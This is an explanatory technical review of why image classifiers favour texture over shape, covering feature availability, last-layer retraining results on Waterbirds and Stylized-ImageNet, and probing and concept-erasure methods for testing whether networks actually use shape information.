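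Kirichenko and colleagues present their results as adding to those of Hermann and Lampinen, who had shown that networks can suppress predictive features. The two studies are consistent, since suppression is strongest when the competing cue is perfect or the ignored feature is much harder, and decoding on Dominoes was also worst in those cases.

### Squares, circles and the order of preference

Kayyam trained networks on a task they could solve using either shape or texture. The images were 28 pixels wide and showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at varying sizes and positions. After training on 5,000 of them, the networks classified new images of the same kind almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified by texture. They were also more accurate when given only texture than when given only shape.

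Kayyam takes this as evidence that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks. However, a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, and a vision transformer also did better with texture alone than with shape alone in the same comparison. Hermann and colleagues had already replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different positions. The modified network's shape bias on the GST set was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Convolution doesn't appear to be the main cause in either case.

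The images may explain much of Kayyam's result. A circle covers 79% of the area of a square of the same width, so the two shapes differ only at the four corners. In an object 12 pixels wide, the corners make up about 31 of 144 pixels. Stripes and dots differ across the whole object. Position and size also vary, so the corners don't appear in a fixed place.

Trifeature has the opposite balance, with large shapes and fine textures that appear at random angles. This may be why Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favored shape over texture when both predicted the label perfectly. Shape was also easier to decode from their networks before training. The same measurement on squares and circles would show whether texture was easier to decode there.

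The two studies also differ in that Kayyam recorded how networks classified images with conflicting cues, whereas the Trifeature study measured what a probe could decode. Shape could be easier to decode than texture in a network that classifies by texture, as it was in the convolutional layers of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet. The findings would therefore be compatible even if both studies had used the same images.

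Park and colleagues confirm that a network without convolutions can follow texture, and show that the order of training matters. In one experiment, the label was one of four shapes, and each shape usually came with its own texture. A small convolutional network classified 5.6% of conflict images by shape and 87.9% by texture, and a small transformer classified 3.8% by shape and 93.7% by texture. But when the convolutional network trained first on images with random textures and then on images with predictive textures, it classified 81.2% of conflict images by shape.

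That advantage didn't last in a harder test with photographs of ten kinds of object. Networks that first trained with uninformative textures labelled 30.5% of conflict images by the object and 6.8% by the texture. After one pass through images in which texture was highly predictive of the label, they labelled 4.7% by the object and 82.7% by the texture. After 48 passes, they labelled every conflict image by its texture. This may help explain why Islam and colleagues found no lasting benefit on stylised images when a network trained on SIN was then trained on ImageNet.

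Architecture still made a difference in some of these experiments, so Kayyam's claim that it matters is reasonable. When trained on handwritten digits whose textures always matched the class, a tiny convolutional network correctly identified 3.2% of conflict digits, while a tiny attention-based network identified 48.0%.

### Predictivity and availability

The effect of size in these images is an example of what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. The paper distinguishes this from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label.

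To vary them independently, they generated two features, z(1) and z(2), and combined them into an input:

x = a(1) × z(1) × w(1) + a(2) × z(2) × w(2)

Each w is a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. A larger a makes a feature more available, meaning that it varies more strongly in the input, without making it more predictive. The researchers compared each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier, whose classifications do not depend on a. When the features differed enough in availability, the networks relied too much on the more available one, even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth and was much smaller in linear networks.

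The paper describes the trade-off exactly for a simplified version of a wide network with one hidden layer. Let μ be the average value of a feature in one class and −μ its average in the other, so a larger μ means a better predictor. The feature with the larger a × μ has more influence. For example, if shape predicts the label 90% of the time and texture 85%, μ is 1.28 for shape and 1.04 for texture. Texture then has more influence if its a is more than about 1.24 times that of shape.

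In images, the natural counterpart of *a* is the area a feature covers. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures containing a circle and a square. The colour of each shape gave evidence about the label, and the network relied too much on the larger shape. In composite photographs of birds on land or water, shrinking the background made networks better at identifying birds in unexpected surroundings. Texture usually covers an object's whole surface, while the outline covers only a thin strip, so texture could have an advantage on ImageNet even if it predicts the labels no better than shape does.

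Availability is harder to separate from predictivity outside experiments that control which cue predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from trained networks and found that it rose when a feature agreed with the label more often, so a high measured value may partly reflect predictivity.

Differences in how strongly a network encodes two features don't show how much it uses them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output an easy and a difficult feature separately. The networks output both with perfect accuracy, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. Adding or subtracting the direction associated with the difficult feature could reverse the network's output for that feature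 without changing its output for the easy one, so the network was using the difficult feature despite encoding it weakly.

The same study trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour accounted for the most variation in ordinary convolutional networks, while shape accounted for the most in ResNets. Both kinds of network learned shape more slowly than colour. When the images contained three objects and the questions changed, colour and texture accounted for more variation than shape in both kinds of network. The amount of variation due to shape therefore depends on details of the architecture and the task, even when the network must always report shape accurately.

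The size of a feature can also affect a linear classifier that receives the network's activations. In the earlier example with s for shape and 5t for texture, the classifier put 96% of the score on texture because texture varied more. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds a similar preference for simple features in linear probes and reduces it by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that every direction varies equally. In the example, whitening would remove the effect of the factor of 5 if shape and texture disagreed in at least some training images. Some of a network's preference for texture could therefore arise in its final layer, even if the earlier layers encoded shape well.

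## Retraining only the final layer

If an ImageNet network encodes shape but its final layer gives shape too little weight, new weights on the same features should change how the network classifies cue-conflict images. Researchers can test this by freezing every layer except the last and retraining the last one on images in which texture does not predict the label.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues, who also ran the Dominoes experiment, call this method deep feature reweighting. They start by training a network in the usual way on all the training data, including any misleading cue in it. Then they discard the final layer and freeze the rest. They take a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and misleading cue is equally common, and record the network's pooled features for each image. The last step is to fit a new final layer to these features. With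 two classes, one weight per feature is enough, and the fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|w(1)| + |w(2)| + … + |w(2048)|)

The second term penalises large weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

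The main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, in which the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, so only 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The groups are the four combinations of bird type and background.

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the network scored 93.7% with the same weights. A network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%.

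The original final layer must therefore have given the bird substantial weight, but the background outweighed it in some images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a whole image were close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background separately. Waterbirds is thus a real example of the earlier two-feature classifier, with its score of 0.3s + 1.0t.

In one comparison, however, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on the original images, even though the backgrounds in its training images had never predicted the labels. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy even if a network hasn't learned to rely on backgrounds.

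Retraining the final layer on about 500 balanced images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, averaged over five runs. That is as good as training the whole network on evenly mixed backgrounds, which gave 91.9%. But average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a helpful cue for most images.

### Retraining on stylised images

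Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to texture by replacing the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and training the new layer on the roughly 1.2 million images of SIN. They trained a second version of the layer on ImageNet and SIN together. With so many images, they didn't need the penalty on large weights.

The table compares these networks with networks in which every layer was trained on the same images. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

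| Layers trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| All | SIN | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| All | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| All | Both, then ImageNet | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Final only | SIN | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Final only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

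Retraining only the final layer on SIN raised shape bias by 12.6 points, but the network remained texture-biased and lost almost 11 points of accuracy on ImageNet. Training every layer on SIN raised shape bias by 60 points, about five times as much.

The fraction is very different for the mixed training set, where training every layer on both kinds of image raised shape bias by only 13.3 points and retraining the final layer alone raised it by 9.2, or 69% as much. Retraining the final layer also produced most of the improvement on ImageNet-R, but little of the improvement on ImageNet-C, which seems to require different features. ImageNet accuracy barely fell.

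The researchers repeated the mixed version on a vision transformer that had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. Its shape bias rose from 36% to 39.9%, its ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 79.7%, and its ImageNet-C accuracy from 49.7% to 52.0%. The rise in shape bias could be partly chance, because it is small and only some of the GST images count towards the measure. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested six networks in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, and between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images counted for each network.

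These results don't show that the retrained networks recognise more shapes, because Kirichenko and colleagues report shape bias but not shape match. In the standard ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues, a fall in texture match from 48.4% to 22.7% would alone raise shape bias to 34%. Training the final layer on SIN could easily cause such a fall, because texture is useless for classifying SIN images.

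The network trained on both sets and then on ImageNet alone has a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's, yet Geirhos and colleagues found that its features work better for detecting objects in a scene. Kirichenko and colleagues, who describe this task as segmentation, therefore suggest that the network extracts good shape features but that its last layer still gives more weight to texture.

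The evidence for this is weak. The last phase of training changed every layer, not just the final one. Islam and colleagues found hardly more shape units in this network than in the standard one, and its masks on stylised images were no better. Retraining only its final layer on SIN would be a fairer test. If its features capture shape better, shape bias should rise well above the 34% reached with the standard features.

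### Retraining on ordinary photographs

A new final layer might change shape bias simply because it starts from different random weights and learns from finished features instead of features that are still changing. Hermann and colleagues ran a suitable control, though on AlexNet. They froze the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained network, reset its three fully connected layers and trained them again on ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels. Shape bias was 30.6% before and 29.9% after, and ImageNet accuracy was 57.0% both times.

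A single linear classifier trained directly on the last convolutional layer had a shape bias of 33.2% and an ImageNet accuracy of 53.1%. One-layer and three-layer classifiers trained on these features with ordinary photographs therefore have much the same preference for texture.

The retraining also used larger crops than the original training. Larger crops reduce texture bias when the whole network is trained on them, but they made no difference when only the final layer was retrained, so they probably reduce the bias by changing the convolutional features.

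Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, also tested final-layer retraining on Waterbirds and three other datasets. Earlier work had reported that retraining could help even if the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the two sets separately. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, and worst-group accuracy fell when they were less balanced.

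The training images therefore largely determine how a new final layer weights the features it receives. The labels alone can't explain the preference for texture, because SIN has the same labels as ImageNet. Texture predicts those labels well in ImageNet's ordinary photographs but less well in SIN, so a new final layer trained on ImageNet learns to rely on texture again.

Shape bias also depends on the features that the final layer receives. Besides the rotation task, Hermann and colleagues tested exemplar and SimCLR, two methods that train a network without labels to give altered copies of the same photograph similar activations. With a final layer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, ResNet-50's shape bias was 14.4% with the exemplar features and 37.0% with the SimCLR features. The difference is probably due in part to the stronger colour changes and blur in SimCLR's copies. Kirichenko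 and colleagues produced a narrower range, from 21.4% to 34.0%, by changing the final layer's training images.

### Why shape bias stops at 34%

The gain on SIN may be modest because the final layer causes only part of the texture bias, and because the pooled features lack most of the shape information that a 1,000-class classifier would need. Telling a cat from a bottle takes much less shape information than telling dozens of dog breeds apart, so a probe can do well on 16 shape classes even if the features can't support the full task. Shape is also harder to decode after pooling than before it, and the final layer gets its input after pooling.

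The contrast with Waterbirds fits this explanation. On Waterbirds, retraining only the final layer worked as well as training the whole network on balanced images, but on SIN it produced only a fifth of the change in shape bias.

But comparing the standard network with one trained entirely on SIN does not cleanly measure how much shape information the standard features lack, because the two networks also differ in their texture features. An ImageNet network probably has a feature for elephant skin, which a new final layer has to learn to ignore, while training on SIN would not encourage a network to develop one.

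SIN may be a poor dataset for teaching the final layer to use shape. Its textures come from paintings, which rarely contain anything like elephant skin. Suppose a feature responds strongly to elephant skin and faintly to the outline of an elephant. On SIN, the faint response is a fairly reliable sign of an elephant, so the new final layer gives the feature a positive weight for "elephant". On a GST image of a cat with elephant skin, the same feature responds strongly and pushes the classification towards "elephant". Shape bias would then stay low even if the features contained plenty of shape information.

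The same mechanism could explain why the network with only its final layer retrained on SIN still classifies 65.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 60.3% for the network trained entirely on SIN. Features that respond weakly to repainted objects would respond strongly to the original photographs.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found features of this mixed kind in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, coloured patches stuck to the skin appear only in benign cases. Some features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but mainly to the patch when there was one. Retraining the final layer can change the weight of such a feature, but it can't keep one response and discard the other. Le and colleagues base their finding on a few examples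 and caution that their maps of what a feature responds to may be inaccurate.

Retraining the final layer still raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but it lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from classifying more lesions as malignant, since malignant cases were much rarer in the original training data than in the balanced set. Le and colleagues also reproduced the Waterbirds gain.

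Earlier layers could contain shape information that the pooled features have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky tried this idea on other cues in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), training the new classifier on features selected from all layers of a ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, and HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions.

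| Dataset | Features from last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gains are small, and the gain on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers. So earlier layers add little for these cues, but they could add more for shape because pooling discards position. Hameed and colleagues did not test SIN.

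The way Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new layer may also have limited shape bias. In their other experiments, they found it important to retrain on images the network hadn't seen. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with new images but 80.7% with reused ones. SIN consists of repainted versions of the photographs the network had trained on, and the mixed set includes the photographs themselves. A network's features fit its training images better than other images, so the new layer may have learned to rely on features that work less well on images outside the training set.

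The most informative missing result is the retrained network's accuracy on new Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) images. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with its original final layer had a top-five accuracy of 16.4% on SIN, while Geirhos and colleagues reached 79.0% by training the whole network on SIN. If retraining only the final layer brought accuracy close to 79%, the frozen features would contain nearly all the information needed, and the low shape bias would have to come from texture features that remain among them. If accuracy stayed near 16%, the pooled features would lack that information, or a linear classifier would be unable to extract it.

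Without that number, the 34% is evidence only that the final layer's weights are responsible for some of the texture bias, because changing them alone changes how often the network follows texture. How much shape information those weights leave unused is still unknown, and the features may be able to support a figure above 34%.

### What a new final layer can't reveal about the old one

A retrained final layer is a linear probe with ImageNet's classes as its labels. If it succeeds, some weighting of the features gives the right answers, but researchers learn nothing about the original weights because retraining replaced them.

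In the two-feature example, the old score might be 0.3s + 1.0t, which gives shape some weight, or 1.0t, which gives it none. Retraining on images with random texture puts all the weight on s in both cases. The retrained classifiers are identical because they depend only on the features and the new images. The improvement on conflict images is also the same because both old classifiers followed texture in every full-strength conflict.

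Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new final layer to classify Waterbirds images, using features from a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. The original final layer had no output for "waterbird" or "landbird", so it could not have been using or ignoring the information for that task. The features were probably already there because ImageNet contains many species of bird. When the researchers trained a network on Waterbirds without ImageNet, a new final layer reached only 53.9%.

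The grey-background test is much better evidence than retraining that the original Waterbirds classifier used the bird, because the researchers kept its final layer and changed only the images. Baker and colleagues ran a similar test for shape by showing black silhouettes to VGG-19, an ImageNet network, which recognised some of them with its original final layer. Retraining that layer could not have shown that VGG-19 used contours, however high the new classifier's shape bias.

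## Interventions on the information itself

One can test directly whether a network uses shape by changing only the shape information in its activations, keeping the original final layer, and seeing whether the class scores change. No published study seems to have done this in a texture-biased convolutional network, but researchers have tried the same methods on other concepts in image networks and language models.

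### Nudging activations along a concept direction

The smallest possible change is a tiny step in the direction that represents a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a method on this idea called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and trains a linear probe to tell their activations at some layer from those of random photographs. The concept direction v, with length 1, is the direction in which the probe's score for the concept rises fastest. The sensitivity of class c to the concept, for an image with activations h, is

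S = (score of c at h + εv − score of c at h) / ε

for a very small ε. This is the directional derivative of the class score along v. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 50%.

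Kim and colleagues also tested their method, TCAV, on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were correct. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it varied with how often the captions had been correct. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

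The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, which is its main weakness for comparing shape and texture. In the earlier classifier with the score 0.3s + 1.0t, the sensitivity of "cat" is 0.3 to shape and 1.0 to texture on every image. Both concepts therefore get a TCAV score of 100%, although texture decides the class whenever the two conflict at full strength. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities, which would distinguish the two concepts. Both versions measure only a slope, and in a nonlinear network the effect of a tiny step may poorly predict the effect of removing the concept.

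### Erasing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed whole properties from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as a word's part of speech, and deleted the directions that the probe relied on. For a probe with a single list of weights w, the deletion is

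h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) × w

After this step, the probe's weighted sum is zero for every input. A new probe may still find the property in other directions, so the researchers repeated the process until probes were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's own word-prediction layer.

Any large deletion could harm a network, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results on ordinary text, where BERT can see the word it has to predict.

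| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

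The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but deleting this information does no harm, so BERT appears not to use it at that point. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that deletion caused. The random deletions were a necessary control because, for fine parts of speech, they alone lowered BERT's accuracy by 38 points.

The result for phrases changes a little when BERT has to predict hidden words, as it did in training. Deleting information about where phrases start then lowers accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowers it to 57.5%. This small difference shows that information can look unused on one kind of input and slightly useful on another.

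Later methods erase a concept in a single step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. The smallest edit that achieves this is

h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − m)

where m is the overall average activation, W rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, Q keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The averages of 16 shape classes can differ in at most 15 independent directions, so this method would remove at most 15 from ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

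The choice of images matters more than the choice of method. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture belong to the same class, so making the average activations of cats and elephants equal would erase information about fur and elephant skin along with the outlines. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the relationship between the activations and the network's task, but SPLINCE can't help with these photographs because the shape label and the task label are the same. Researchers would have to find the shape directions using images in which shape and texture vary independently, as they do in the full collection of 1,280 images from which the GST set comes.

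### Swapping activations between two images

Instead of deleting information, researchers can replace it with the corresponding information from another image. They run both images through the network, copy some activations from the source image into the target image's computation, and let the network finish. If the answer moves towards the source image's answer, the copied activations influence it. To swap only a concept, they can copy just the part of the activations that lies along the concept's directions:

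h′ = h(target) + P(h(source) − h(target))

Here P is a projection, which keeps the part of a list of activations that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest.

In their counting experiment, Huang and Chang swapped the complete activations of one patch at a time, in one layer at a time, between pictures. Their 12-layer vision transformer was trained on ImageNet and then on the counting task, and could count up to ten objects perfectly. One test used a picture with a square and a rectangle, and a second picture with only the square.

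In the early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the picture with only the square changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the square's activations from the two-object picture into the one-object picture also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. This was more surprising, because the square is in both pictures, so copying its activations adds no object. The square's patch must have carried some information about the rest of the picture, although probes recovered the total number of objects from such patches poorly.

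In the final layers, the total was easy to decode from object patches, but swapping them had no effect. Only the class token, an extra list of activations that summarises the whole picture for the classifier, still affected the answer. Probes could read the total from the class token by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tried 20 pairs of pictures and found the same general pattern. With more objects, the swaps moved the answer toward the correct total but often not all the way. They suggest that attention copies information from the object patches to the class token in the middle layers and has stopped by the end of the network.

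The middle-layer result is weaker because swapping a whole patch moves everything in it, so the effect could come from information related to the count that a probe for the exact total would miss. The late-layer result is more secure, but it depends on the architecture. A patch in a transformer can become irrelevant once the class token stops taking information from it. In ResNet-50, the final layer receives an average over every position of the last feature maps, so shape information can't be cut off this way. It can only cancel out in the average or receive no useful weight.

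### The arithmetic of the final layer

After pooling, the only step left in ResNet-50 is linear, so researchers can calculate the effect of an intervention exactly. Let P be the projection onto a shape subspace, meaning the set of directions that carry shape information, and let w(c) be the final layer's weights for class c. Apart from a fixed offset, the class score is

w(c) · h = w(c) · Ph + w(c) · (h − Ph)

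The shape subspace contributes exactly w(c) · Ph to the score, so deleting it lowers the score by that amount, whatever else the image contains. In earlier layers, the effect of deleting shape also depends on the other activations, because later steps set negative values to zero.

Suppose a network has four pooled features. An image with a cat's outline and elephant skin gives the feature values h = (2, 1, 3, 1). The final layer's weights are (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for "cat" and (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5) for "elephant". The scores are 3.4 for "cat" and 4.5 for "elephant", so the network classifies the image as an elephant.

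Let the shape subspace be the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The image's value along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so Ph is 2u, or (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Ph contributes 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 2.0 to "cat" and 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 to "elephant". The control is a random direction of the same length, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which contributes 0.4 to "cat" and nothing to "elephant".

| | "Cat" | "Elephant" | Difference |
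|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 3.4 | 4.5 | −1.1 |
| Shape direction deleted | 1.4 | 3.9 | −2.5 |
| Random direction deleted | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

Deleting shape changed the difference between the scores by 1.4, compared with 0.4 for the random direction, but the label stayed "elephant" in every row. This network uses shape, but texture outweighs it, so counting only the labels would miss the effect of deleting shape.

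If the first two weights for "cat" were instead 0.5 and 0, the same as those for "elephant", shape would add 0.6 to both scores. Deleting it would lower both equally, so neither the probabilities nor the label would change. A probe would decode shape equally well with either set of weights. Shape's effect on the classification depends on how much the shape subspace changes the differences between class scores.

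A control needs more than one random direction, because the result varies from one to the next. Averaged over all possible directions, deleting one of four dimensions removes a quarter of each score, and deleting 15 of ResNet-50's 2,048 would remove 0.7%. A stricter control would also choose random directions in which the activations vary as strongly as they do in the shape directions. Otherwise shape might look important only because its directions account for more of the activations. Researchers should also subtract the average features before calculating the contribution, since a part of Ph that is the same for every image carries no information about shape.

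### Directions that probes find and networks don't follow

The calculation is exact for any given P, but P might be the wrong subspace. Two 2026 studies show how far a probe's direction can differ from the features that drive a network's output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, here 16,384. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements.

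They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and by how sensitively the model's answer responded to a small change in the feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, and 22 of the top 200. They then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
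| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score more than three times as much as deleting the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the deletions hadn't simply broken the model.

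The title makes the result sound more negative than it is. Deleting the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction as a whole did influence the model. Alignment was a poor guide to the effects of individual features, largely because it doesn't account for how active they are. Deleting 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers. On held-out statements, features high in both rankings had a fairly small advantage over similarly sized sets aligned only with the probe, at 12.2% against 8.5%. All of these figures come from one layer of one model.

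Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a more serious failure in probes without a penalty on large weights. They studied probes that predict a number. If the activations are described along directions that vary independently of each other, the probe's weight for each direction is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of only 0.001 and a covariance of 0.01. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the faint direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.10.

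They tested this on 8,000 names in Llama-2-7B, another language model, using probes that predict a person's birth year. They swapped two people's activations along each probe's direction and measured how close the model's predicted decade came to the second person's. For comparison, they trained another direction to make these swaps work as well as possible.

| Direction | Error in decoding the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
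|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The model has an error of 13.7 with no swap. The probe that decoded the year best on its training data therefore had a direction with almost no influence on the model. This probe did worse than the penalised probe on held-out names, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the unpenalised probe also decoded better on held-out data, and changes along its direction still had almost no effect.

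The penalised probe looks good partly because Emneby and colleagues chose λ using the results of the swaps. Their theory covers probes that predict numbers, whereas shape probes predict classes. But the problem could easily arise with shape. The GST probes on ResNet-50 had far more activations than training images, so many directions would have fitted the data. If a swap along one of them left the class scores unchanged, the probe might have found the wrong direction, and the network could still be using shape.

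### Side effects and backup routes

Even with the right directions, deletion may remove more than the intended concept. In a set of images, cat outlines may correlate with a certain position in the frame or traces of the original fur, and the erased directions would include those too. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the deleted property back as an explicit label and retraining the word-prediction layer. For most properties, accuracy recovered fully or almost fully. But after they deleted 738 directions for grammatical relations between words, it recovered only to 73.8%, so they had evidently removed other information too.

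Deletion may also remove too little. Linear erasure makes the class averages equal, but cats and elephants could still differ in how widely their activations spread around the average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score may still rank members of one group above the other despite equal averages. A network's label comes from the highest of many scores, and taking the highest is not a linear operation, so the label could still depend on some of the remaining shape information.

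Edited activations can also be unlike any the network normally produces. ResNet-50's pooled features are never negative, but subtracting a projection can make them negative. The final layer only adds these features up, whereas earlier layers could react in ways unrelated to shape. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unnatural values can activate pathways a network never uses on real inputs. Swapping reduces this risk because every copied value comes from a real image, although the combination may still be unnatural.

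Researchers can make the opposite error, concluding that a network does not use a property when it does, if later layers rebuild the property after it is deleted. Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on later ones. On ordinary text, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the deletion, so the later layers had recovered most of the property from information the linear deletion left behind. If researchers deleted shape from an early layer of ResNet-50 and saw no effect, later layers might likewise have reconstructed it. *LEACE* partly solves this problem by erasing the concept again at every layer.

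### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

Islam and colleagues set "shape units" to zero but passed the result to a read-out module instead of the network's own classifier. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on the network's own classifications. They set the channels (feature maps) of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to zero one at a time, ran the GST images through the rest of the network, and counted how many images lost their shape label and how many lost their texture label each time.

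One channel in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, which another method had classified as a detector of spiral textures, also responded to car wheels and clocks. Removing it eliminated 18 shape labels and 22 texture labels. On average, removing one of AlexNet's texture detectors eliminated almost twice as many texture labels as shape labels.

AlexNet initially gave about 2.8 times as many texture labels as shape labels, and removing these channels reduced the shape labels by a larger proportion, so the result is not good evidence that the channels mainly serve texture. The shape labels may have been less decisive, so that any damage would have changed them, and there was no control with random directions. The experiment shows that channels which help AlexNet classify by texture also help it classify by shape, so removing whole channels can't isolate shape information.

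Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, kept only the strongest activations across the image in every channel of a layer in a trained AlexNet or VGG-16, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised shape bias on cue-conflict images to about the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison, without retraining. They argue that strong activations encode structure and weak ones encode texture. This is a rough way to suppress texture, and the paper reports shape bias but not shape match, so the rise could come mostly from fewer texture classifications.

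A decisive experiment could use ResNet-50's pooled features and its original final layer. Researchers would find the directions in those features that encode shape, using images with every combination of shape and texture, and hold out some object photographs for testing. The existing 1,280 images are too few for 2,048 features, so researchers would need to make more, preferably with texture only on the object. After they erase the shape directions, a newly trained shape probe should do no better than chance on the held-out objects, while a texture probe should do about as well as before.

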